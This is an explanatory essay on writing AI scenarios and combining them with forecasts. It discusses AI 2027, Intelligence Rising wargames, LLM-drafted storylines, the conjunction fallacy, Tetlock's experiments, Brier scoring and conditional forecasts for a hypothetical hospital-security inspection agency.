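The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) drafted its scenarios year by year. Scenarios that began the same way shared the same text until an event set them apart, so readers can see exactly where they diverge. CFG also explained why certain developments did not happen, such as why some scenarios have no powerful open-weight models. Many writers omit such explanations, so readers can't tell whether the writer ruled out a development or forgot it.

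CFG added numbers that readers can compare with the stories. It started from an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 arithmetic operations for the largest AI training run of 2024 and gave each scenario a growth rate that falls over time. In Plateau, the rate starts at 2.5 and is then multiplied by 0.7. If this happens every year, the largest run grows 2.5-fold in 2025, 1.75-fold in 2026 and about 1.2-fold in 2027, then shrinks in 2028. This fits the storyline A bright winter, in which a big training run in 2027 disappoints and nobody trains a new large model in 2028. In Take-off, where the figures are 3.5 and 0.9, the largest run still doubles in 2030.

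The dates in CFG's Diplomacy scenario are less consistent. The notes on computing power put a major AI incident in 2028, while the notes on automated research put the "Nova Breach" in late 2027. If these are the same event, one of the dates is wrong. A single table of dates for each storyline would prevent such conflicts.

### Working forwards and backwards

Exploratory storylines usually run forward from today and normative ones backward from the end, but writers can use either direction for both.

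Working forward helps writers find unintended consequences, because each actor responds only to what has happened so far. But writers who work this way tend to continue current trends and seldom arrive anywhere strange, so they may never reach a future that the client needs to think about.

Working backward, by asking what had to be true a year before the end and then a year before that, is a good way to expose deadlines. For a full agency to be open when the hacking system arrives in 2029, somebody would have had to approve it in 2021. But a determined writer can find a path to almost any ending, and the people involved may have no reason to take the steps it requires.

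A group can work in both directions. One person works backward from the ending and lists what it requires. Another, who hasn't seen the list, works forward from today using only the actors' motives and constraints. If the forward draft doesn't reach the ending, the group can check which of the listed requirements are missing and ask whether anything would plausibly bring them about.

Storylines about a future that the writer wants need this check most. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes what the group thinks should happen. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. At one branch point, China secretly tries to build AGI despite the agreement. According to a reader of the blog who quotes the storyline, such a project would have less than a 10 percent chance of success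 in that scenario and would not be worth attempting.

The reader disagreed, because slowing down the United States could be a goal in itself. China might sign the agreement and continue the secret project even if it expected the project to fail. The objection is good because the 10 percent figure is decisive only if winning is all China wants. When a storyline depends on a country cooperating, writers may be tempted to give that country motives that make cooperation easy. It would help to have somebody argue for the secret project as strongly as they can.

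### One detailed storyline instead of a set

Some writers concentrate on one future. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year account of how AI might develop. CFG, which used it as a model, describes it as following a single timeline through growth in computing power, technical breakthroughs and organisations' incentives. Kokotajlo had planned to continue to AGI and beyond, but he says he lost his nerve and stopped at 2026.

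*AI 2027* was the continuation, this time written by a team. It drew on trends, expert feedback, wargames and Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI. In one ending, companies and countries keep racing and people lose control of AI. In the other, the leading American project slows down in time for people to keep control.

The AI Futures Project says it writes at this length to work things out step by step, without relying on high-level abstractions. This does make gaps in the reasoning more likely to show up. A writer can put "competition intensifies" in a two-page scenario without knowing what it means, but describing the company's board meeting in a particular month requires deciding who is there, what they know and what they are afraid of.

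Detail also makes a storyline easier to grade. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post welcoming *AI 2040*, credits *AI 2027* with predicting the rise and rapid spread of AI coding agents in early 2026. It also praises the "eerie accuracy" of Kokotajlo's record from 2021 to 2025. His 2021 post anticipated chatbots, models that reason in steps, and the use of more computing power when answering. But the blog's author, Scott Alexander, co-wrote *AI 2027*, and his praise is too general to count as a grade. The 2021 post is also famous partly because it did well, so judging how impressive it was would require knowing how many other people wrote detailed AI storylines that year and how theirs turned out.

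The closest thing to a proper grade for *AI 2027* comes from two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who estimated in February 2026 that events were moving at about two-thirds of the expected pace. The simplest way to read this figure is as a ratio of waiting times. If something happens 12 months after publication in the storyline but takes 18 months in reality, the pace is 12/18, or two-thirds. At that pace, an event that *AI 2027* placed in December 2027, 32 months after publication, would happen 48 months after, in April 2029.

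This is a fairly good result for a storyline with so many dates, but readers shouldn't assume the later events will follow at the same slower pace. The later part of *AI 2027* moves quickly because AI speeds up AI research. Lifland and Kokotajlo could only grade the period before most of that speed-up, so their results are weak evidence on whether it will happen. The real pace could catch up with the storyline if it does. Otherwise, the later events may never come, and calling them "late" would be misleading.

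A pace figure also leaves out whether events happened for the reasons in the story, which matters more to a planner than the month they happened. Suppose a storyline has a government tighten its AI rules because of a cyberattack, but the real government does so because of a trade dispute. A grader would probably mark the prediction right, but a ministry that had planned around cyberattacks would have learned the wrong lesson. Grading would be more useful if someone listed the storyline's claims before the period began, and outsiders then recorded whether each one happened, when, and whether the storyline gave the right cause.

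The main objection to a single storyline is that it brings back single-outcome planning. The two endings of *AI 2027* share everything up to the point where they split, including very fast progress, so an organisation that prepares for both has prepared for two versions of one future. Readers may not notice this, because vivid stories seem more probable than they are. A reader of Astral Codex Ten raised the same problem with *AI 2040*, recalling an argument that the best preparations for superintelligence are quite different from the best preparations for AI that spreads like an ordinary technology. The reader wanted to know how to adapt if progress turned out slower.

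Kokotajlo and his colleagues could fairly reply that five thin stories have a drawback too. If no one has worked out any of them in detail, a ministry may feel prepared for everything without having noticed, say, that its emergency plan depends on one person who will have retired. A planner can get some of the benefits of both approaches by keeping the set but writing one scenario at much greater length, ideally the one in which the order of events matters most. The inspection agency needs only two pages for the "No arrival" scenario and should probably develop "Early arrival" at length, because there a few months determine whether anyone can enforce the law.

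### Handing out the parts

When one person writes both sides of a negotiation, each side tends to make the moves the writer expects. In a role-play, different people take the parts of firms and governments, and a referee decides what their actions lead to. The referee may use judgement, written rules or dice.

Role-plays vary widely in how much time they take. In a short decision game, which takes an hour or two, players get a situation, say what they would do and explain why. A tabletop exercise adds turns and consequences and takes longer to prepare. A full-scale wargame can last a week and need a year of planning. Most ministries would do well to start with a short decision game.

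The best-documented example for AI is Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise that grew out of an unstructured role-play in 2017. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours.

The players usually form four teams, two for governments and two for technology companies. Typical teams are the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent. A turn covers two years and goes roughly like this:

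- The teams negotiate.
- Each team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and decides how to use its AI researchers and computing power. It can keep either choice secret.
- All the teams commit before they know what the others have chosen.
- The referee works out the results. These depend partly on each team's budget and on its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power, and sometimes on dice.
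- New AI products create problems, such as disinformation, which the teams can try to fix or ignore.

Research moves through four levels. The top level is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. Each team has its own conditions for winning, and in some outcomes everybody loses.

Most games had 8 to 12 players, though a few at conferences had up to 60. Players included students, insurers, think-tank staff and employees of AI companies. In 25 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

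In many games, companies raced one another, and governments responded to the last problem instead of the next one. Teams also formed national blocs, with the Chinese government and the Chinese company practically acting as one player. Theft of AI secrets was among the most common events, and it often surprised the leading team near the end. Several teams tended to reach the most advanced AI on the final turn. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from getting there.

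In almost every game, the referee explicitly offered the team with the most advanced AI the choice of delaying its release. The most worrying result is that no team ever delayed because of safety concerns, even though many of the players already worried about AI risk and somebody had often spent the whole game speaking up for safety.

### Did the players find this out, or did the rules?

Some of these patterns could come from the design of the game or from the people who played it.

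| What kept happening | What might explain it apart from the real world |
|---|---|
| Companies outran governments. | The designers built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. A government also gets only two policy actions every two years. |
| Teams stole AI research. | Cyber power is one of the few things that a team can build up, and it helps a team to win. Secret actions are allowed. |
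| Partners broke agreements to slow AI down. | The referee may ask each partner in private whether it wants to break the agreement. |
| The runner-up attacked at the end. | After the last turn nobody can retaliate. |
| China took safety at least as seriously as the United States. | Most of the players were European or American and felt less at ease in Chinese roles. |

Knowing which turn is the last probably affects play a great deal. A team that knows the game will be over in ten minutes has little reason to keep a promise or protect its reputation, whereas real governments expect to deal with one another next year. The same effect may explain why no team delayed its AI, since a team that waits on the final turn has usually lost its chance to win. But players who worried about AI risk had more reason than most people to wait, and they still didn't. The result is therefore some evidence,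 though weaker than "0 out of 43" suggests.

When several teams deploy the most advanced AI, each rolls the dice separately, and one failure is enough to cause a bad ending. If each team had an 80 percent chance of rolling "safe", two teams would both succeed 64 percent of the time, and three teams would all succeed only 51 percent of the time. The dice rule alone therefore makes a world with several winners more dangerous. In reality the risks might rise and fall together, because companies copy one another's safety methods.

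Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit most of the weaknesses in their evidence. The three referees also designed the game and co-wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. They regularly swapped lessons, so their impressions are not independent. The paper mostly reports that things happened "often" or "in quite a few games", without counts.

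Running the games made the referees much more worried about a war over AI, and more willing to accept China winning the race if Western countries kept their autonomy. They may be right about the danger of war, but if the rules make the runner-up attack, watching it attack forty times is not much better evidence than reading the rules.

In 2023 the team added a "policy tree" to the game, based on research into how to govern advanced AI, and excluded the games that used it from the study. If governments acted earlier in those games, then their delay in the previous ones came partly from players not knowing what a government could do. Anyone running a role-play can make a similar comparison by playing it twice with one rule changed. For example, the referee could roll a die after each turn to decide whether the game ends, so that nobody knows which turn is the last.

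A role-play also can't reveal anything about people who aren't in it. The main roles in Intelligence Rising were giant companies, while much of the real progress in those years came from start-ups such as OpenAI. The referees brought in start-ups only as outside shocks.

The results of a game seem worth considering, though games are better at suggesting moves than at showing how likely those moves are. For the inspection agency, a half-day game might have teams for the ministry, an AI company, a hospital and the attackers, with somebody from hospital security playing an attacker. A note-taker would write down the reason for each move. If the attackers ignore the hospital and go after the firm that services its scanners, that attack belongs in the storyline. Meeting in person is worthwhile, because the referees of Intelligence Rising found that players in the same room paid more attention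 and had more creative ideas.

### A pandemic exercise just before a pandemic

Event 201 shows what an exercise can achieve when a similar crisis soon follows. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran it in New York on 18 October 2019, with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. Fifteen players from business, government and public health advised the world on a fictional coronavirus that killed 65 million people in 18 months. They debated who should get scarce medical supplies, whether to restrict travel and trade, and how to rescue economies and respond to false information.

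These became real arguments in 2020. The organisers had also published recommendations, including bigger international stockpiles and advance plans for governments and companies to work together. But the first known COVID-19 patients fell ill about two months after the exercise, which was too soon for anyone to have filled a stockpile. Event 201 is therefore good evidence that a role-play can identify the right problems, but almost no evidence about whether governments act on what they learn from one. In January 2020 the organisers had to state publicly that they had not predicted the outbreak.

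### Letting a language model write the draft

A language model can write fifty storylines faster than a workshop can write one, but the fifty may be much alike. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) had ten models write stories for 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction. They then compared the stories in threes, asking which of two was closer in plot to the third. Software did most of the judging, and the method used for the main comparison agreed with human judges 82 percent of the time.

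A model's story was closer to another model's than to a person's in 83 to 91 percent of the comparisons, depending on the model. Even people's stories were usually closer to a model's story than to another person's. D K and Hatzel conclude that the leading models write something like the average human story. Such a story can be good on its own, but the stories in a scenario set need to differ from one another.

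Asking the models for variety barely helped. In one test, they wrote in turn, were given every earlier story and were told to write something as different as possible. Their stories still resembled one another far more than they resembled the human ones. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's word choices more random, also did little to increase variety for most of the models tested.

The stories were 200 to 300 words long, and all the writers worked from the same prompt. A planner, however, would give the model a different combination of drivers for each scenario, which should at least produce different endings. The events leading to those endings might still be alike, with the same whistleblower and emergency summit in every storyline. A simple check is to remove the final page from each storyline and see whether a colleague can tell which scenario the rest belongs to.

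Abdelwahed and colleagues note that storylines from language models read smoothly but often contradict themselves. Readers check smooth prose less carefully, so they are more likely to miss the mistakes. It helps to fill in the table of events first, have the model write from it, and then have somebody who hasn't seen the table extract the dates and causes from the finished text into a second table. Any difference between the two tables is either a mistake or an idea worth discussing.

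How people use the model also matters. In *Envisioning the Future Using Generative AI*, Zoccarato, Toletti and Lettieri (2025) found that people used ChatGPT for corporate foresight in three ways. Some handed over the whole task, some used it to expand ideas they already had, and some went back and forth with it to revise their own thinking. Expanding existing ideas is the riskiest of these for scenario work, because an official who already expects slow progress can get a long, well-written account of slow progress within a minute and will probably feel better informed afterwards.

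Handing the whole task to the model has a less obvious drawback. *Co-Creating the Future with AI* argues that participants should help create the material if it is to change what they think is possible. That is plausible, though worth testing. An official who has argued for an hour about why company B would release an unsafe system is likely to remember the answer. For the inspection agency, the officials and experts should therefore fill in the motives and constraints themselves. The model can suggest rival motives for them to reject and write the prose at the end.

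## Using forecasts with scenarios without being misled by the stories

The Early arrival storyline has a careless company, two students who want a ransom and a frightened Parliament. These details let the minister test a plan. They also make the storyline easier to believe, although each one makes events less likely to happen in exactly that way. Anyone who uses scenarios with forecasts has to avoid judging a story more probable because it is vivid.

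### Why detail lowers the odds

Suppose a storyline has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier steps have happened. Most readers would accept every step, but the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. At 90 percent per step, it is about 35 percent. Each step would need a chance of about 93 percent for the whole storyline to be as likely as not. A storyline with as many dated steps as *AI 2027* is almost certain to be wrong somewhere.

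This multiplication works only if each 80 percent assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If people estimate each step on its own, and the steps tend to happen together, multiplying gives too low a probability. In the extreme case, where a single cause would bring about all ten steps, the whole story has an 80 percent chance. A critic who multiplies ten separate estimates and calls a scenario nearly impossible may be wrong too.

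The outcome of a storyline can also be much more likely than the storyline itself. The chance that two students shut down a hospital's scanners in May 2029 is tiny, but a criminal gang could do the same damage in another year, and the minister would have just as few inspectors. The storyline might have a 1 percent chance, while the broader scenario, in which the hacking system arrives before 2032 and hospitals are still easy to break into, might have a 25 percent chance.

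The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested how people judge such cases at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Their 115 subjects were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios at work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations, both in that year. The combination cannot be more likely than the suspension, because every future that contains both events contains the suspension. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent in the first group and 0.47 percent in the second.

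The pair published this result in 1983, and people now call the error the conjunction fallacy. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the experiment, rules out the explanation that people took "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion", because each group saw only one of the two statements. The essay then asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

People seem to overestimate the chance of two events together mainly because one is a plausible cause of the other. It is easier to judge how likely a suspension would be after an invasion than to judge the chance of both, and the easier answer raises the estimate. Motives have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank by likelihood what the police might conclude. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23 percent ranked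 it above his being a drug addict. When the option added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, 50 percent did. This is a problem for scenario writers, because every event needs a motive, and the motives make the finished storyline seem more probable than it is.

Stories also make plans seem more likely to succeed than they are. "The agency opens on time in 2035" is a single chain of sensible steps that is easy to picture. The agency could open late because of a lost court case, a bankrupt builder or many other unlikely events. Nobody writes a storyline for each of these, but together they may be more likely than the agency opening on time.

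People make this error less often when they are asked for a count. In another of the pair's experiments, 65 percent of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When the question asked how many of 100 particular men fell into each group, only 25 percent made the error. This fell to 11 percent when students also had to say first how many of the 100 were over 55. Psychologists disagree about why. Some think that counting makes people notice that one group contains the other, while others think that "probable" has several everyday meanings and a count has only one. A planner can use the method whichever explanation is right, by asking, "Out of 100 futures, in how many does the system arrive before 2032? In how many of those are hospitals still easy to break into?"

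### When the chances add up to 158 percent

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years scoring experts' political predictions for his book *Expert Political Judgment*. He divided the experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who combine many small ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes generally forecast better, but they did badly when Tetlock put some of the experts through scenario exercises, one on whether Canada would break up and another on the Japanese economy.

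The Canadian exercise took place around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence. The experts' probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 100 percent, as they should. The experts then gave probabilities to more specific futures, which combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and degrees of bad feeling. According to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, the total rose to 158 percent on average and to 209 percent among the foxes. The economist Bryan Caplan writes in *Mind Wide Open* that the foxes who specialised in the subject made this mistake most, and that the experts raised their estimates for events that did not happen.

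Specialists may be more vulnerable because they know enough to see how almost any future could come about. Hedgehogs avoided the error by dismissing the strange futures, though presumably they would also have dismissed one that was going to happen.

The experts then scaled their probabilities down to add up to 100 percent, but the foxes did not return to their original estimates, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. In a hypothetical example, an expert gives Canada a 22 percent chance of breaking up, then reads eight stories about how it might happen and gives each one 10 percent, for a total of 80 percent.

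| Outcome | At first | After eight stories | After scaling down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays together | 78% | 78% | 49% |
| Canada breaks up | 22% | 80% | 51% |
| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

The expert now thinks that Canada will probably break up, although the only new information is that somebody wrote eight stories about it. With four stories, the final figure would have been 34 percent. The total is still correct, so anyone who checks only the total will miss the error.

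A scenario set can have the same effect. The hacking system arrives in three of the inspection agency's four scenarios, so an official who gives each scenario equal weight will put its chance of arriving at 75 percent, only because the workshop wrote three scenarios that include it. It seems safer to estimate that chance before anyone reads the scenarios, and then divide it among the three in which the system arrives.

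Two exercises are too few to show how large this error usually is. The experts also gave numbers while they imagined the futures, which many scenario workshops don't ask people to do. Leaving out the numbers would hide the error but might not prevent it, since people can believe too strongly in several futures at once without writing anything down.

### Writing scenarios and reading them

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether scenario exercises reduce overconfidence, though consultants often sell them as a cure for it. Schoemaker found in 1993 that considering several scenarios made people less confident in their predictions, while Kuhn and Sniezek found in 1996 that it made them more confident.

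In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) point to a difference that might explain why confidence fell in some studies and rose in others. People had written the scenarios themselves in the studies where it fell, while researchers had given them finished ones in the studies where it rose. People may take their own scenarios more seriously, or a finished set may make them feel that somebody has already thought of everything. If the pattern holds, a minister who only receives the final report could become more certain while the people who wrote it become less so. But the studies also differed in other ways, and a change in confidence does not necessarily mean better forecasts. Schoemaker found no effect on accuracy.

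Newby-Clark and colleagues tested whether imagining things going wrong would make people's plans more realistic. In their first experiment, students described how they would finish an assignment due within three weeks. Some wrote a best case, some a worst case and some a realistic account. The worst cases averaged nearly six problems, while the realistic accounts averaged about half a problem, which made them much like the best cases. Everyone then predicted when they would actually finish.

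The worst cases made no significant difference to these predictions. On average, the students expected to finish 1.35 days before the deadline but finished almost exactly on it. Nobody expected to miss the deadline, but 20 percent did. In a later experiment, students wrote both a best case and a worst case, and their predictions followed the best case regardless of which they wrote first. The dates implied by the worst cases would have been more accurate.

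The students might have ignored the worst cases because they found them far-fetched. To check, the researchers had 98 students write plausible or implausible stories about completing their tax returns. Plausible optimistic stories made people expect to finish sooner than implausible ones did, but plausibility made no difference for pessimistic stories. Then 98 other students each read one of the stories and predicted when its writer would finish. These readers did take pessimistic stories into account, but gave them too much weight. They expected the writers of pessimistic stories to finish 6 days before the deadline, but those writers finished an average of 13 days before it. They expected the writers of optimistic stories to finish 20 days before the deadline, but the actual average was 11.

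The ministry that wants the inspection agency is in the same position as the students. Its officials can write a grim storyline in which the building is three years late and still tell the minister that the agency will open in 2035. Someone with no stake in the project should read both a good and a bad storyline, find out how long similar agencies took, and then estimate the opening date. An earlier study had some success in making students' predictions more realistic by having them start from when they usually finished such work, but it combined this with a scenario, so it isn't clear which part helped.

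The participants were students working alone on short tasks that they largely controlled. Ministries work in groups and can appoint someone to argue for the bad case. Newby-Clark and colleagues acknowledge that Shell's more formal process may work differently.

Scenarios can also make forecasts worse. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) gave 68 business students graphs of weekly demand for six phones and tablets. The students forecast the next week's demand for each product and decided how many of each to make, up to 750 units in total. Some received only the graphs, while the others also received an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, worded either mildly or strongly.

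| What the students received | Average error of forecasts (units) | Average customer service level | Expected total sales (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs only | 16.9 | 44.9% | 665 |
| Graphs and mildly worded scenarios | 24.3 | 42.2% | 628 |
| Graphs and strongly worded scenarios | 23.4 | 42.6% | 643 |

Forecast errors were about 40 percent larger with scenarios, and the worse forecasts led to worse production decisions. Ordinary forecasting software had an average error of 10.7. The scenarios did not reduce overconfidence either, since nearly all the students in every group greatly underestimated how much demand could vary. Yet the students who received scenarios rated their usefulness for forecasting at more than 4 out of 5.

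The likely reason is that people read too much into the latest figure. The researchers had generated the graphs from random variation around a fixed average of 125 units, so a high final week was only chance. Each extra unit in the final week raised a student's forecast by about 1.1 units without scenarios and about 1.5 with them. The students apparently believed whichever scenario agreed with the latest movement and ignored the other. Officials could easily do the same with AI, taking the Take-off scenario seriously when a company releases an impressive model and Plateau when a model disappoints.

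The experiment's design put scenarios at a disadvantage, though. Expected demand was 125 regardless of the scenarios, so they contained no useful information and could only mislead. A good scenario about AI might give an official information that no graph contains. The scenarios were also a paragraph long and concerned the following week, which is very different from how planners use them. The next section describes field experiments with freight planners that are closer to real use.

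### What 45 minutes of training can do

The best evidence that scenario thinking can improve forecasts comes from a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. For *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues recruited more than 2,000 people and randomly assigned them to different kinds of training and teamwork. Participants forecast world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012.

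Some forecasters had no training, and others had about 45 minutes of either scenario or probability training. Scenario training taught them to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. Probability training taught them to look for similar past cases, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

The researchers scored everyone with the Brier score. For each possible outcome, they took the forecaster's probability, subtracted 1 if the outcome happened or 0 if it didn't, and squared the result. The score is the sum of these squares, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 if it happens and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50 percent on a yes/no question scores 0.5 either way.

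These are the first year's average scores for people who worked alone, on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Across all the year's forecasts, scenario training improved accuracy compared with no training, and probability training improved it more. The differences were modest, but the training was short. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers four years of the tournaments and reports that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent.

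The experiment can't show whether imagining scenarios made people more accurate, because the scenario training also taught them not to let the probabilities of competing outcomes add up to more than 100 percent, not to write incoherent scenarios and not to predict too much change. *Better forecasting*, a guide that describes the course, lists the 100 percent rule alongside identifying drivers and considering best and worst cases. That rule may account for most of the improvement. If so, it would help to explain why Tetlock, who took part in both studies, found that scenarios harmed forecasts of Canada's future but seemed to help in this experiment.

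The tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average. Learning to forecast three months ahead probably builds habits that help with ten-year forecasts, but the tournament did not test that. An hour of probability training for everyone in the inspection agency's workshop would still be worth including before anyone writes a storyline.

### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) gives no probabilities for its five scenarios. Many scenario writers also omit probabilities, for better reasons than avoiding a bad accuracy score.

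One reason is that long-range probabilities are hard to test. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored experts' forecasts and then asked how the results would have changed if history had gone differently. The experts' advantage would have been larger if Iran had got a nuclear bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Because one event can change the result of twenty-five years of scoring, a planner should be wary of anybody who claims to know that the Take-off scenario has a 15 percent chance rather than 30.

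Putting a probability on a scenario can also end a useful discussion, because an official who sees "5 percent" beside it may skip it, even if it would be the most damaging. Some scenarios also depend on what the client does. For example, the probability that an international agreement gets signed depends partly on whether the government asking for the forecast intends to sign it.

Some people say that a unique event has no probability. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) mentions this view and the usual reply that every event is unique in some respects, but forecasters can still compare it with a wider class of similar events. This reply is weaker for AGI because people disagree about which past events are similar.

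Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments*, argue for using numerical probabilities because they avoid the vagueness of words. If a report calls a scenario "a real possibility", one reader may think of 10 percent and another of 60, and they can agree on a budget without discovering that they disagree about how likely the scenario is. Nobody can check afterwards whether the phrase was accurate, either.

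Leaving probabilities out of scenarios doesn't stop readers from supplying their own. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 scenarios of future emissions and declined to say which were more likely. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers would then have to guess the probabilities themselves, despite knowing less than the scenario writers. Some of the scenario writers replied that assigning probabilities would imply knowledge of future societies that nobody has.

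The next set of climate scenarios, published about a decade later, had four pathways and again gave no probabilities. The highest pathway, RCP8.5, was named after the 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre that it reaches in 2100. It assumed no climate policy and an enormous increase in coal use. Researchers used it often, partly because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation in a climate model. Many studies and news reports called it "business as usual", and readers came to treat it as the future to expect. In 2020 the researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked their colleagues to stop describing it that way, because the world was not burning nearly as much coal as it required. Other scientists replied that total emissions since 2005 had stayed close to the pathway, so it was still useful for studying the next few decades.

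The label "business as usual" implied that RCP8.5 was likely, without anyone having to defend a probability. A rough probability on the cover might have prevented some of the confusion. It might also have been wrong, since a panel asked in 2011, after a decade of rapid growth in Chinese coal use, could have considered RCP8.5 highly likely. But people could have argued with the estimate and, as coal use slowed, revised it more easily than a label.

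Sarma and colleagues argue that planners should prepare for AI as they would for a war over Taiwan, without debating precise probabilities. They also warn against planning around futures that are comfortable and seem probable. This is good advice about how to use a workshop's time, but a ministry still needs some idea of the odds before deciding whether to spend a million or a billion.

The best compromise is probably to give probabilities to the broad scenarios and never to the storylines. The writers can print them in a separate table, with the range of the experts' answers beside the average, so that readers see how much the experts disagree. They should also note how much damage each low-probability scenario would do. Where the outcome depends on the client's choice, the writers should leave out the probability and say what follows from each choice.

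### Turning scenarios into questions

Forecasters can score a question about whether a named event happens by a given date, but not a scenario such as "Early arrival". In 2025 the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit, worked with the forecasting site Metaculus to have forecasters answer questions drawn from two hopeful pathways for AI that the institute had written. In one, AI remains a set of tools under human direction, and in the other, development is decentralised and concentrates on defensive technology. This is an easy way to find which steps in a storyline informed outsiders doubt. It doesn't give the probability of the whole pathway, because ten steps that each look likely may still not all happen.

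In 2020, J. Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed writing a cluster of such short-range questions for each scenario. The answers gradually show which scenario the world is moving towards. The best questions are those whose answers differ between scenarios. "Will AI companies release new models in 2028?" is a poor question because the answer is yes in nearly every future.

Suppose a scored panel gives the inspection agency the invented weights below. The scenarios need slightly broader definitions than before, so that every possible future belongs to exactly one of them. In Early arrival, the hacking system appears before 2032, and in Late arrival, it appears from 2032 to 2037. In both, hospitals are still easy to break into when it appears. In Repaired hospitals, the system appears before 2038 but most hospital software is already fixed. In No arrival, no such system exists before 2038. The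 question is whether a survey in June 2028 will find that at least 60 percent of hospitals use software that its makers still update.

| Scenario | Weight now | Chance of "yes" in this scenario | Weight after a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early arrival | 25% | 20% | 11% |
| Late arrival | 17% | 40% | 15% |
| Repaired hospitals | 28% | 80% | 48% |
| No arrival | 30% | 40% | 26% |

The planner uses Bayes' rule to get the last column, multiplying each weight by the chance of "yes" in that scenario and dividing by the sum of the four products. For Repaired hospitals, the product is 0.28 × 0.8 = 0.224. The four products add up to 0.462, and 0.224 / 0.462 is 48 percent. After a "no", Early arrival would rise to 37 percent instead.

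The products sum to 46 percent, which is the chance of "yes" implied by the panel's own figures. Somebody should also put the question directly to forecasters who haven't seen the table. An answer of 45 percent would fit the table, but 20 percent would contradict it, because the table could produce 20 percent only if Early arrival were certain. In that case, the group has to find out whether the error is in the weights, the chances within each scenario, or the outside forecasts.

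It is important to write the middle column before the survey comes out, because an official who has already signed a sheet saying what a "yes" would mean will find it harder to explain that answer away. The review of Tetlock's book reports that when events surprised the experts, foxes changed their estimates by about 59 percent of the amount Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by only 19 percent.

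### Asking what would happen if

Sarma and colleagues suggest that decision-makers have made little use of forecasts partly because forecasts don't show what difference a decision would make. A minister who hears that a major attack on a hospital has a 20 percent chance of happening still doesn't know whether an inspection agency would reduce it. The researchers recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate the chance of one event if another happens. A panel might give the chance of an attack by 2036 if Parliament lets inspectors block the release of AI systems, and the chance if it doesn't. Scenarios are a good source of these conditions because their writers have already worked out which choices seem to matter.

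But it is easy to misread the answers. Parliaments tend to pass strict laws when there is already danger, so the futures with a law may have more attacks even if the law works. Take an invented case in which the world is equally likely to turn out dangerous or calm:

| World | Chance that Parliament passes the law | Chance of an attack with the law | Chance of an attack without it |
|---|---|---|---|
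| Dangerous | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| Calm | 20% | 5% | 10% |

The law reduces the risk in both worlds. Yet a perfectly accurate forecaster would give a 41 percent chance of an attack if the law passes and 22 percent if it doesn't, because most of the futures in which it passes are dangerous. A minister who compared the two numbers would wrongly conclude that the law causes attacks.

The planner can reduce this problem by fixing the circumstances in the question. "If the minister signs the order on 1 June 2027, given everything known on 31 May" is better than "if there is ever a law", because the forecaster can't learn much about the world from a signature the next day. This doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the minister may have private information. The planner can also ask the forecasters to explain how the law would change the risk, and check the explanation against the map of influences.

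Conditional forecasts are harder to score than ordinary ones. If the minister doesn't sign, nobody can find out whether the forecast of what would follow signing was right. The tournament that Mellers and colleagues studied included some conditional questions, but most were ordinary. The panel should also answer plenty of ordinary short-range questions on the same subject, because a forecaster who does well on these has earned some trust on the conditional ones.

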